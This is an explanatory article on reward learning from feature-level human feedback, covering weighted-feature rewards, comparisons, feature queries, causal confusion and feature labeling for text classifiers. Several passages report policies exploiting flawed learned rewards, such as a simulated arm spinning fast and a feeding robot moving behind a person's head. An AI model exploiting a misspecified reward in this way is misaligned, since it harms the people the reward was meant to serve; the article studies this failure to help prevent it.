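# Feature-level feedback and human-specified reward features

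## What a reward feature is and what people can be asked about it

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from people what to aim for, instead of starting from a goal that a programmer wrote down. The system learns a reward function, which scores every possible behavior, and then searches for behavior that scores high. Engineers use reward learning because good reward functions are hard to write by hand. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) note in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* that hand-written reward functions often miss something that only becomes important in a new situation.

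Most reward learning relies on feedback about whole behaviors, such as when a person demonstrates the task or picks the better of two attempts. Feature-level feedback is about the individual properties that make an attempt good or bad. Most of the methods come from robotics, but the same idea applies to text that a language model writes.

A robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a cluttered table, and its owner wants the cup kept upright and away from a laptop. This is a fairly standard example in the field. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses it for its experiments, and lecture slides from the University of Washington (2020) include a "laptop task" in which the robot must hold a cup upright and not pass above electronics.

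### The reward as a weighted sum

A feature is a property of a state, a behavior or a text that can be measured and may affect the reward. For the robot, a state is the positions of the arm and the objects at one moment, and a trajectory is the sequence of states from start to finish. Merker and colleagues measure the laptop feature as the horizontal distance from the robot's hand to the laptop. Their cup feature is the length of the hand's "up" direction projected onto the true vertical, which is 1 when the cup is upright and 0 when it is on its side.

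Write $\phi_i(s)$ for the value of feature $i$ in state $s$, and add those values up along a trajectory $\tau$ to get $\Phi_i(\tau)$. The usual reward is then linear:

$$R(\tau) = \theta \cdot \Phi(\tau) = \sum_i \theta_i \, \Phi_i(\tau)$$

Each $\theta_i$ is a feature weight, a number for how much feature $i$ counts and in which direction.

As a made-up example, suppose each trajectory has only three states, with distances in meters. Trajectory A goes nearly straight across. The cup stays upright (1.0, 1.0, 1.0), but the hand passes close to the laptop (0.4, 0.1, 0.4). Trajectory B swings wide (0.4, 0.6, 0.4) but tips the cup on the way (1.0, 0.8, 1.0), a tilt of about 37 degrees that would spill a full cup. Summing each feature over the three states gives $\Phi(A) = (3.0, 0.9)$ and $\Phi(B) = (2.8, 1.4)$, with uprightness first and laptop distance second.

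An owner whose weights are $\theta = (1, 2)$ scores A at 3.0 + 1.8 = 4.8 and B at 2.8 + 2.8 = 5.6, so prefers B. An owner with $\theta = (4, 1)$ scores A at 12.9 and B at 12.6, so prefers A, and would rather have the coffee pass close to the laptop than tilt.

A feature's weight depends on its units. If the robot measured distance in centimeters instead of meters, the laptop feature would be a hundred times larger, and its weight would need to be a hundred times smaller to express the same preferences. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) therefore rescales its features to a common range, so that a larger weight means a more important feature.

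The set of features available to the learner is its feature space. The learner cannot represent a reward that depends on anything outside this space. Bobu and colleagues stress that this limit holds for any reward model built on the features, whether a weighted sum or a neural network.

### Inferring the weights

The owner knows what she likes but does not have $\theta$ written down anywhere, so the robot has to infer it from what she does. That takes an assumption about how her wishes lead to her actions. The common one is the noisily rational model, under which people usually choose the better option and sometimes slip, and slip more often when the options are close. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that one formula covers many kinds of feedback. If a person picks option $c$ out of a set $C$, then

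$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta R(c'))}$$

The constant β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and when β is large she picks the best option almost every time. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula as the maximum-entropy distribution, the one that assumes the least, for someone whose choices fall short of the best reward by some fixed amount on average. A bigger shortfall means a smaller β.

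Inverse reinforcement learning applies this model to demonstrations. The owner guides the arm across the table a few times, and the learner treats each demonstration as a choice from all the trajectories she could have produced. It searches for the weights that make her demonstrations most probable. For a linear reward with β fixed at 1, the learner compares the average feature totals in the demonstrations with the average totals that its current weights would produce, moves the weights by a fraction of the difference, and repeats this until the totals match. If the owner's demonstrations average 1.4 on laptop distance and the current weights would yield 1.1, the laptop weight goes up.

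An algorithm can match an expert's behavior without finding her reward function. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that its algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own reward function, though it may never recover that function. In the coffee example from Bobu and colleagues, a robot that sees a single demonstration curving around the laptop might as easily conclude that the person likes curved paths as that the person wants it to avoid the laptop.

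Demonstrations are also hard work, particularly on an arm with seven joints. Comparisons are easier. The robot shows two trajectories and the owner picks one, so the set of options has just two members and the formula shrinks to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(B \text{ over } A) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,[R(B) - R(A)])}$$

For the owner with weights (1, 2), B's reward is higher by 0.8. She picks B 50% of the time at β = 0, 69% at β = 1 and 98% at β = 5. In a small pilot with real users, Basu and colleagues estimated an average β of 1.6 when people only compared driving trajectories, and 5.65 when people also reported which feature had decided their choice. The gap surprised them, and they suspected that part of it came from their algorithm choosing easier pairs in the second case.

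Since β multiplies the reward, doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Choices alone therefore cannot separate β from the scale of the weights, so a method has to fix the scale another way. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) does this by capping the length of the weight vector at 1.

### How little one comparison settles

Suppose the owner picks B. Here are six possible owners, with the probability that each would have given this answer at β = 5.

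| Weights (upright, laptop) | What this owner wants | R(B) − R(A) | Probability of picking B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | Both, distance more than uprightness | 0.8 | 98% |
| (0, 1) | Distance only, spills are fine | 0.5 | 92% |
| (1, 0.5) | Both, uprightness more than distance | 0.05 | 56% |
| (−1, 0) | A tilted cup, laptop irrelevant | 0.2 | 73% |
| (−2, −0.5) | A tilted cup close to the laptop | 0.15 | 68% |
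| (4, 1) | Uprightness at almost any price | −0.3 | 18% |

The first five rows all favor B, for largely unrelated reasons, and two of them describe a person who would like the coffee spilled. The sixth isn't ruled out either, since an owner like that picks B by mistake nearly one time in five. The robot therefore learns little from the answer. If it began with equal belief in all six (17% each), it would end up with 24% on the first row and 4% on the last.

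Jeon and colleagues describe a comparison under a linear reward as cutting the space of possible weights in half with a flat boundary. Here the boundary is the line where $-0.2\,\theta_{upright} + 0.5\,\theta_{laptop} = 0$, and the person's answer is evidence for the weights on one side of it. If two trajectories have equal totals on a feature, comparing them gives no information about that feature's weight. In their example, a robot crosses a room with a rug in it, and comparing two paths that both reach the goal teaches the robot about the rug but nothing about the goal. A demonstration of the same task rules out more, because the alternatives the person passed over include paths that never reach the goal.

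More comparisons narrow down the weights, but each one gives at most one bit of information, and real tasks have more than two features. The owner knows why she picked B, though the comparison doesn't record her reason.

### Asking about the features themselves

Robots asked people about features before anyone used the answers to learn rewards from comparisons. *A survey of robot learning from demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes experiments by Maya Cakmak and Andrea Thomaz in which robots asked their teachers for labels, for demonstrations, or about features, as in "Should I keep this orientation at the start?" Participants judged the robot smartest when it asked about features, but a robot can seem smart without learning much. What it learns depends on the question, and there are at least six to choose from.

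1. *Which feature mattered?* Basu and colleagues show two trajectories, ask which is better, and then ask which feature was most responsible for the preference. If the owner picks B and names the laptop, the distance term must outweigh the uprightness term, so $0.5\,|\theta_{laptop}| > 0.2\,|\theta_{upright}|$. Taken at face value, that answer leaves only the first three rows of the table.

2. *Which way does it count?* The answer is a sign. "More upright is better" removes both owners who want the coffee spilled, and the robot does not have to show a trajectory to get it. It leaves the size of the weight open.

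3. *How much does it count?* A number that the owner reports is her stated importance for the feature, as opposed to the inferred importance, which the learner calculates from her choices. The two need not agree. Bobu and colleagues call people notoriously unreliable at putting precise numbers on their preferences, and the units cause trouble as well, since few people could say what a weight of 2 per meter feels like. A question about trade-offs gets around the units: an owner who finds A and B equally good has told the robot that $\theta_{laptop} = 0.4\,\theta_{upright}$.

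4. *What does it look like as it grows?* Someone who cannot write a formula for "too close to the laptop" can still move the arm from right above it to a comfortable distance. This gives the robot a feature trace, a sequence of states along which one feature steadily falls from high to low.

5. *What should not matter?* The answer is an invariance, a change in the input that should leave the reward as it was. Swapping a blue mug for a red one would be an example. In *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (2021), a few simple questions let the robot discard parts of its input that had no bearing on the concept it was learning. This sped up learning considerably for all nine concepts tested, though with simulated answers in place of human ones.

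6. *What is absent?* The owner watches the robot and names something it does not measure at all. "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" is the example in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), and the sentence conveys both what to avoid and why. An answer like this enlarges the feature space, where a sign or a number only adjusts a weight.

### Three faults in the features and one in the data

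Which question to ask a person depends on what is wrong with the feature set. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* distinguishes three ways a feature set can fail to fit the person: it can lack something relevant, include something irrelevant, or describe the right thing at the wrong level of generality.

A missing feature does the most damage, because the robot goes on learning and learns something false. Suppose the arm measures uprightness and nothing else. It sees a total of 3.0 for A and 2.8 for B, and the owner picks B. With one feature, the only weights that make this answer more likely than a coin flip are negative, so the robot concludes that she likes her coffee tilted. Another comparison of the same kind will strengthen the conclusion. Keeping track of uncertainty does not help either, as Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying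 Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, point out: such methods weigh the available hypotheses against each other and never consider that all of them may be wrong. (Their remedy is to estimate β along with the weights and treat a low value as an alarm.)

An irrelevant feature can mislead a robot when it happens to correlate with a relevant one. If a bowl stands beside the laptop, every path that avoids one avoids the other, so the robot cannot determine from the data which one the owner wanted it to avoid. It may then steer around bowls even on tables with no laptop.

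A feature can also be too narrow or too broad. If the owner wants the cup kept away from electronics, "distance to the laptop" leaves out the phone next to the laptop. "Distance to any object" covers the phone, but it also pushes the cup away from its own coaster.

There is a fourth problem that no change to the features will fix. The robot has the laptop feature, correctly defined, and the data leave its weight undetermined. Merker and colleagues call such a feature underspecified. To describe how it comes about, they give every feature its own rationality coefficient, which stands for how much care the person took over that feature while demonstrating:

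$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i \, \theta_i \, \Phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

Only the product $\beta_i \theta_i$ appears in the formula. If the owner was so busy keeping the cup level that she paid no attention to the laptop, then $\beta_{laptop}$ is near zero, and every value of $\theta_{laptop}$ fits her demonstrations equally well. If she doesn't care about the laptop, $\theta_{laptop}$ is near zero and the demonstrations look the same, with the arm passing the laptop sometimes at ten centimeters and sometimes at fifty. More demonstrations given with the same divided attention will not distinguish the two cases, but comparisons can if they involve the right feature. In the model of Merker and colleagues, a comparison between two trajectories yields no information if they agree on all the features the person attends to. The robot therefore has to show her two paths that differ in their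 distance to the laptop, and it helps to tell her to look at that distance.

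## Choosing where the features come from

The coffee robot started with two features, uprightness and distance to the laptop, which somebody had to supply. Its builder can write them as formulas by hand, or give a neural network the raw positions of the arm and the objects and let it learn what to measure while it learns the reward. The builder can also have people teach the features one at a time, and ask about the reward only afterwards.

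### Features written by hand

A robot needs little data to learn a reward from a short list of features. With two features, it has two numbers to learn, and a few demonstrations may be enough. Bobu and colleagues argue from statistical learning theory that a smaller feature set allows fewer reward functions, so the person has fewer to rule out.

The guarantee of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, that it nearly matches the expert without recovering her reward function, also rests on the reward being linear. Call the robot's rule for choosing actions its policy, $\pi$, and write $\mu(\pi)$ for the average feature totals that the policy produces. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the policy's average reward is $\theta \cdot \mu(\pi)$. The gap between the robot and an expert with policy $\pi^*$ then has a ceiling:

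$$|\theta \cdot \mu(\pi) - \theta \cdot \mu(\pi^*)| \le \|\theta\| \, \|\mu(\pi) - \mu(\pi^*)\|$$

If the robot's feature totals come within 0.1 of the owner's, she loses at most about 0.22 of reward, because her weights (1, 2) have length √5. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents matching the totals as a practical way around the ambiguity of rewards. The 2008 method of Ziebart and colleagues also matches feature totals.

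The guarantee holds only if the owner cares about nothing outside the list. It also depends on the units, as *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) points out. In kilometers, a one-meter mismatch in laptop distance is 0.001, but the owner would still lose 2 points.

Perhaps the best argument for hand-written features is that an outsider can check them. For example, a hypothetical self-driving car earns 1 point per kilometer and loses 3 for a crash. If it crashes halfway through a 10-kilometer trip, it scores 5 − 3 = 2, which is more than the 0 it would score by staying parked. With a penalty of 100, staying parked scores higher than a certain crash, but driving still scores higher for any car that averages more than 100 kilometers between crashes, which is a terrible safety record. Raising that threshold to a million kilometers would take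 a penalty of a million points.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applies this kind of arithmetic to nine published reward functions. Seven of them scored the crash above staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine would score driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American 16- or 17-year-old, by the paper's rough estimate. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where the comparison is unfair. Nobody could do this arithmetic on the weights of a neural network with thousands of them.

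### What designers get wrong

The weights were readable, but they turned out to be bad. Knox and colleagues also asked how the designers had arrived at them. All eight teams that described their process had written down a linear reward and then adjusted it by trial and error until the trained car behaved acceptably.

Driving is a hard case because there are many things to care about and many people are affected. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tried a much easier one in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was supposed to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, and it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Participants chose a reward for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, along with a learning algorithm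 and its settings.

Even so, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was not the intended one, at least when the food and water were in opposite corners. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. These numbers look sensible individually, but the algorithm adds up the reward over all 200 steps, so the best policy is to stand at the water and keep drinking. Most participants had reasoned the same way, rating how good each situation was without considering how the ratings would add up.

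Even with trial and error, participants often chose poorly. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easiest layout, 15 had already tried and dropped a reward that did much better under at least one of three standard algorithms. This evidence comes from one toy task, and Knox is an author of both studies, so independent replication would be useful.

The features in the grid experiment were fine, though. Hunger and thirst were all that anyone needed, and the participants went wrong on the numbers. That is a reason to stop setting weights by hand, and a builder can do that while still writing the features by hand: people's choices can set the weights, as in the coffee example. (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, have language models write the list and preferences set the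 weights.)

Omissions are harder to fix, since no weight can make up for a missing feature. Knox and colleagues list eight things that a driving reward should cover, including passenger comfort, wear on the vehicle and effects on people outside it. Official measures such as miles per collision cover two of them. A reward that leaves out comfort doesn't penalize the discomfort of hard braking. Other features are missing because nobody thought of them. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) gives the example of a robot whose designer never considered lava, so its terrain classifier produces a meaningless reading when the robot reaches some. Designers also add features that stand in for good driving without being part of it, as in 13 of the 19 publications that Knox and colleagues reviewed. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more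 room.

### Letting a network find the features

End-to-end learning does not require a person to list the features. A network maps the raw state to a reward, and its inner layers learn whatever features help explain the human data. Bobu and colleagues trace the version that learns from demonstrations to 2016 papers by Wulfmeier and colleagues and by Finn and colleagues. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used end-to-end learning with comparisons.

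Learned features are attractive because people can care about things that nobody thought to write down, or could. The robot in the previous section measured only the cup's uprightness, so it wrongly inferred that its owner liked the cup tilted. A network that also received the laptop's position as input could at least find the real explanation.

It also has the chance to find many wrong ones. Go back to the table where a bowl always stands beside the laptop. Rescale both distances so that 0 means touching and 1 means far away, and suppose that they are equal in every state of the training data. With weights $w_1$ for the laptop and $w_2$ for the bowl, the reward is

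$$R = w_1 x + w_2 x = (w_1 + w_2)\,x$$

Only the sum of the weights makes a difference. If the owner compares a state at 0.8 with one at 0.3, weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give a reward gap of 0.5, and so a 92% chance that she picks the more distant state at β = 5. The two sets of weights fit every other comparison on such tables equally well, so the robot can't distinguish them by collecting more comparisons or by using a held-out test from the same tables.

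Then somebody moves the bowl to the other end.

| Weights (laptop, bowl) | Training state (0.8, 0.8) | Far from laptop, at the bowl (1, 0) | Over the laptop, far from bowl (0, 1) | Some way from both (0.6, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| (3, −2) | 0.8 | 3 | −2 | 0.6 |

If the owner cares only about the laptop and the robot has settled on (0, 1), it will carry her coffee over the keyboard and score that as perfect.

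In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) use the term "feasible set" for the rewards that fit the data equally well, and propose choosing the behavior whose lowest score across that set is highest. Here that is the behavior in the last column, where the robot keeps some distance from both objects and scores 0.6 whichever weights are true. If the owner never cared about bowls, this is 0.4 less than the robot could have scored.

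A hand-written list can have this problem too, as the example with only two features shows. But the builder can notice that two named features always move together, and can shift the bowl for one comparison or ask the owner about it. Nobody has such a list to check when the input is a camera image.

### Causal confusion in experiments

Researchers call this failure causal confusion. A model comes to depend on something that merely accompanied the right answer during training. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) mentions a well-known case from the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level and agents learned to run right instead of getting the coin.

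Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured the damage on three simulated tasks with known true rewards, in which an arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch. The team mixed random actions into an expert policy at six levels, from none to all, and used the true reward to label which trajectory in each pair was better. This gave 52,326 comparisons per task, far more than any owner would be willing to label. A network learned a reward from these comparisons, and reinforcement learning then trained a policy on that reward for a million steps. The team also trained a policy on the true reward for comparison.

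| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success, policy trained on learned reward | Success, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

These reward models were good by the usual test, and poor training doesn't explain the bad policies either. On the reaching task, the learned reward gave the bad policy 45.0 and the good one 3.4, so reinforcement learning had found behavior that the learned reward scores highly.

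That behavior was folding the arm and spinning it very fast. In the training data, fast states happened to be slightly better. The network had only 13 input numbers for this task, 8 of which played no part in the true reward. Performance got worse almost in proportion to how many of those 8 the team left in, so this can happen even when the input isn't a camera image.

The feeding robot failed in another way. Nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from in front, and the network learned to reward a smaller *signed* difference between spoon and mouth. The robot therefore moved past the mouth and behind the person's head, which made the difference smaller still. Deleting irrelevant inputs didn't help, because the spoon's position relative to the mouth does matter and the network had learned the wrong relationship between that position and the reward.

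More data helped with feeding, where success rose from 6% to 44% to 60% as the number of comparisons grew from 780 to 7,140 to 52,326. It barely helped with itch scratching. A penalty for straying from the training data made the results worse. In a preliminary trial, Tien and colleagues also collected new comparisons on the robot's latest behavior for 50 rounds, but the policies remained poor. They still think active data collection is promising, though their results give it little support.

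Accuracy on held-out comparisons was a poor guide to policy quality throughout. Some models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data.

The one exception was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, for which the learned reward roughly agreed with the true one with 7,140 or more comparisons. End-to-end learning does well when someone has already supplied the right feature, and HalfCheetah's true reward depends on little besides forward speed, which was already among the inputs.

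Two more of their results support this. In one setup, the feeding robot succeeded 97% of the time, but only 4% when the team hid the food particles from the reward model. So even end-to-end learning depends on a feature list, its inputs, and the builder can leave something off it. In the itch-scratching task, more data, a larger network and cleaner inputs were not enough. Performance rose sharply when the team added a single hand-written feature, "scratched", which records whether the robot has just made a proper scratching motion. The network's inputs already contained the information needed to compute that feature, but it had not learned to do so.

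These results all come from simulated labels, so they show what happens when the comparisons are nearly perfect. When Tien and colleagues added human-like noise, the policies got worse, even though the simulated user mislabeled only about 3% of pairs.

### Later evidence and remedies

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) produced the failure on purpose in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. Their simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, and in training for the picking task the larger cube was always red. The learned reward ranked 98% of new comparisons correctly, but only 54% when the colors were swapped. When the reward was learned from camera images, accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so its scores depended mostly on which cube was red. On the pushing task, without images, accuracy barely fell when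 the colors changed.

The remedy is to attach a reason to each comparison, here "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a vector $\psi$, and the method splits the network's representation $\phi$ of a trajectory into a part along that vector and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

Training then encourages the component along $\psi$ to account for the preference, and the stricter version of the method also requires the remainder to give both trajectories the same score. Accuracy on the swapped colors rose from 54% to 82%, and from 17% to 71% with images. Accuracy was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons included reasons.

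Some of the benefit comes from more varied data. The larger cube was blue in two of the four tasks. Without images, training on all four together raised picking to 71% even when no reasons were given. Extra comparisons of the same kind made little difference unless they came with reasons. The main caveat is that a computer generated the preferences and the reasons, and every reason was true, whereas people may give false ones.

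Reward models for text make the same mistake. In an experiment from *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), a model learned to pick the odd one out from lists of five foods, where the other four always came from a single category, such as fruit. The rule "not a fruit" would solve all of those lists. On lists built around other categories, the model often did no better than guessing, which would be right 20% of the time. For chatbots, the misleading features are usually the length and style of a response. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proposes splitting what the model extracts from a response into two parts and preventing the part that contains length and style from influencing the reward.

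### Building features out of demonstrations

Bobu and colleagues describe several earlier attempts at a middle course, in which the learner constructs a short feature list from the demonstrations themselves. Levine and colleagues (2010) combined simple features with logical "and", which lets a weighted sum express more. If the owner minds the cup being over the laptop only when the cup is full, one weight on "full and over the laptop" can capture that preference, while no pair of weights on "full" and "over the laptop" can. Ratliff and colleagues (2007) grew decision trees to distinguish expert trajectories from non-expert ones. Choi and Kim (2013) used Bayesian methods to infer the features and the reward together.

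Bobu and colleagues object that the methods of Levine and Ratliff still need a hand-made set of basic features to build from. Levine's method also can't handle continuous states, which rules out most robot arms, and Ratliff's does badly when the demonstrators aren't experts. A more basic difficulty is that if the bowl and the laptop always appear together, the demonstrations give no grounds for building one feature rather than the other.

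### Features that people teach

The remaining option is to ask for data about the feature itself. Bobu and colleagues argue that a demonstration makes the robot learn what to measure and how much it counts at the same time, and that separating the two makes both easier. A network learns "distance from the laptop" from a few feature traces in different directions, and the reward then needs only a weight for it. The feature also has a name, so a person can ask about it later. In their experiments, robots that learned this way generally did better than robots trained with deep inverse reinforcement learning, though the advantage was less clear when novices taught them in a simulator.

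The "scratched" result supports this approach indirectly by showing how much one well-chosen feature can help a learner that can't find it alone. But somebody has to realize that the feature is needed. Each feature also takes effort to teach, and some, such as slowing down near objects, are awkward to demonstrate. Causal confusion can also return on a smaller scale. If the owner always moves the arm left, away from both the laptop and the bowl, the robot can't tell whether she is teaching distance from the laptop or distance from the bowl.

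### Which to choose

Learning from raw input won't work for most tasks if the only data is a few dozen answers from one owner, so the builder should write the features or have the owner teach them. Tens of thousands of comparisons make learning from raw input possible, but the itch-scratching robot had that many and succeeded 1% of the time.

How the reward will be used matters at least as much as the amount of data. If the learned reward only has to rank recordings like those it trained on, an end-to-end model with 97% accuracy is good enough, and a feature list would be wasted work. If a robot will search for high-scoring behavior, the search will lead it to behavior unlike the training data, even in a kitchen that never changes, and new objects and rooms will add to the difference. Named features are safer in this case because people can inspect the weights and identify the wrong ones.

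Finally, the choice depends on whether anyone can say what the features are. Distance to a laptop is easy to name and compute, so the builder should write it down and learn its weight from the owner's choices. A comfortable distance from a person's face is easy to show but hard to put in a formula, so it is a good candidate for teaching. When people reliably prefer one behavior but can neither say nor show why, a network on raw input is the only one of these methods that can learn the preference. The builder should then vary everything else in the training data as much as possible, starting with the bowl's position.

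## Telling a classifier which features matter

Researchers asked people about the features of text before they asked about the features of robot motion. A text classifier sorts documents into categories, such as posts about hockey or baseball, and normally learns from documents labeled by a person. Its features are words and short phrases. One of the tasks below had 33,378 features, so a few labeled documents would leave nearly all of their weights undetermined. But anyone who knows the two sports could immediately identify "puck" as a useful feature.

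### Labeling words as well as documents

Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006), in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, let people label documents and also mark useful words. In each round, the classifier picks the document it is least certain about, and the person labels it. The person then looks at ten words and marks the ones that help tell the categories apart. The method multiplies the count of every marked word by 10 and retrains the classifier.

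The multiplication works because of how training sets the weights of the classifier, a linear support vector machine. The classifier adds up the weights of the words in a document and labels the document by whether the total is above or below zero. Training finds the smallest weights that separate the labeled examples by a fixed margin.

Suppose a classifier has two training examples, a hockey post containing "puck" and a baseball post containing "tonight". The smallest weights that score the hockey post +1 and the baseball post −1 are 1 for "puck" and −1 for "tonight", so a new post with both words scores 0 and could be about either sport. If a person marks "puck", each occurrence of the word counts as 10. The smallest weights are then 0.198 for "puck" and −0.0198 for "tonight", with a constant of −0.98, and the new post scores 0.98, nearly as high as the hockey example.

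Raghavan and colleagues tested whether people can pick out informative words. Six graduate students and two employees of a technology company judged words for five tasks before reading any of the documents. Each list mixed the 20 most informative words, calculated from the whole labeled collection, with much less informative ones. On average, 58% of the words people marked were among the top 20, and they found 65% of the top 20. The figures for a classifier trained on 50 labeled documents were only 35% and 38%. People took 2.8 seconds to judge a word and 14.3 seconds to judge a document.

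People don't need to be experts to tell which features matter, though they may miss some through lack of knowledge. One participant kept confusing company earnings with acquisitions when she labeled documents, but she still found 14 of the 20 words for earnings. However, someone also rejected "ct" because she didn't know it stood for cents.

The team then replayed the recorded answers in a simulation. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of the classifier's picks that are correct with the share of relevant documents it finds. A perfect classifier scores 1.

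| Task | 7 documents | 7 documents plus words | 22 documents | 22 documents plus words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Company earnings | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Middle East politics | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.58 |

These gains are overstated because the comparison ignores the time spent on words. By the seventh document, the person has also seen up to 50 words, which take about 141 seconds, as long as ten more documents would. In four of the five tasks, 22 documents without words gave a better classifier than seven documents with them.

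The large exception is Hurricane Mitch. "Storm" appears in half of the stories about it, but also in three quarters of the stories about Hurricane George. "Mitch" appears in 42% of the Mitch stories and none of the George stories. A person sees at once that the name distinguishes the two, but the classifier had hardly begun to learn the topic after 22 documents. For this task and others, most of the useful words came up within about ten rounds, and asking about words after that added little.

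### Generalized expectation

In *Learning from Labeled Features using Generalized Expectation Criteria*, Druck, Mann and McCallum (2008) have people label words with the category they indicate, such as "hockey" for "puck", rather than only mark them as relevant. They use no labeled documents. Each label constrains the model's predictions for unlabeled documents that contain the word.

Write $\hat p$ for the reference distribution, the share of "puck" documents that should belong to each category, and $p_\theta$ for the model's average prediction over those documents. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

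$$D = \sum_y \hat p(y) \ln \frac{\hat p(y)}{p_\theta(y)}$$

If 90% of the documents with "puck" should be about hockey and the model's average is 60%, then

$$D = 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} = 0.365 - 0.139 \approx 0.23$$

in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The penalty drops to 0.04 when the model reaches 80% and to zero at 90%. At 99% it is back up to 0.14, so the model also pays for overconfidence. Only the average counts, which leaves the model free to be sure about some of the posts and unsure about others.

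Druck and colleagues set the 90% themselves and use it for every word, assigning it to whichever category the person names. They decided against letting people give the number because they doubted that people could estimate it accurately. Rough numbers were good enough in their experiments.

A few constraints can't determine thousands of weights, so the method also penalizes half the square of each weight. Suppose that posts with "puck" usually contain "goal", and that satisfying the constraint takes a combined weight of 2. Putting all of it on "puck" gives a penalty of 2²/2 = 2, while putting a weight of 1 on each word gives a total penalty of 1²/2 + 1²/2 = 1. The model therefore learns a weight for "goal", which nobody labeled. This is useful for sports posts, but the same penalty would split the coffee robot's laptop weight equally between the laptop and the bowl that always stands beside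 it.

Three people tried the method on three tasks, each with 100 words and 100 documents. They labeled words 3.7 times faster than documents. In separating posts about IBM computers from posts about Macs, one minute of labeling words gave 80% accuracy, compared with 77% after ten minutes of labeling documents. By the end of the sessions, the average difference in accuracy was only one percentage point, so the benefit of labeling words is mostly speed.

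Feature labeling still requires a way to choose candidate words. For movie reviews, Druck and colleagues first used the true labels to pick the 50 best candidates. A simulated person accepted about 44 of them, and the classifier reached an F1 of 0.80. When an algorithm instead picked 50 candidates by clustering unlabeled reviews, the simulated person accepted about five and the F1 fell to 0.62. The clusters probably reflected what the films were about more than whether the reviewers liked them.

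### DUALIST

Settles (2011), in *Closing the Loop*, built DUALIST, a program that shows documents on one side of the screen and candidate words on the other, with one column of words per category. People can label documents or words, and can type in words of their own.

DUALIST uses a naive Bayes classifier, which estimates how often each word occurs in each category. Labeling "puck" as hockey adds 50 imaginary occurrences of the word to hockey's count. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, no labeled documents and every word starting with one imaginary occurrence in each sport, "puck" has a probability of 1/1,000 in both hockey and baseball. After the label, its probability is 51/1,050 in hockey, about 4.9%, and still 0.1% in baseball. If the two sports are equally common, the classifier now gives a post with one "puck" a 98% probability of being about hockey. DUALIST then applies this classifier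 to the unlabeled documents and retrains on its predictions, giving them a tenth of the normal weight.

The 50 is as arbitrary as the 90% above, and it mattered just as little. Accuracy was fairly stable for any value below 100.

Five members of Settles's research group used the program for six minutes at a time on three tasks. They took 3.2 seconds to label a word and 10.8 to label a document. In 13 of the 15 trials, they got clearly better classifiers than by labeling documents alone. In one of the other two, the user labeled only four words, all of which he had chosen himself, and answered none of the program's questions. In the other, the user gave 71% of his word labels to one category, university course pages, and the classifier then assigned too many pages to it.

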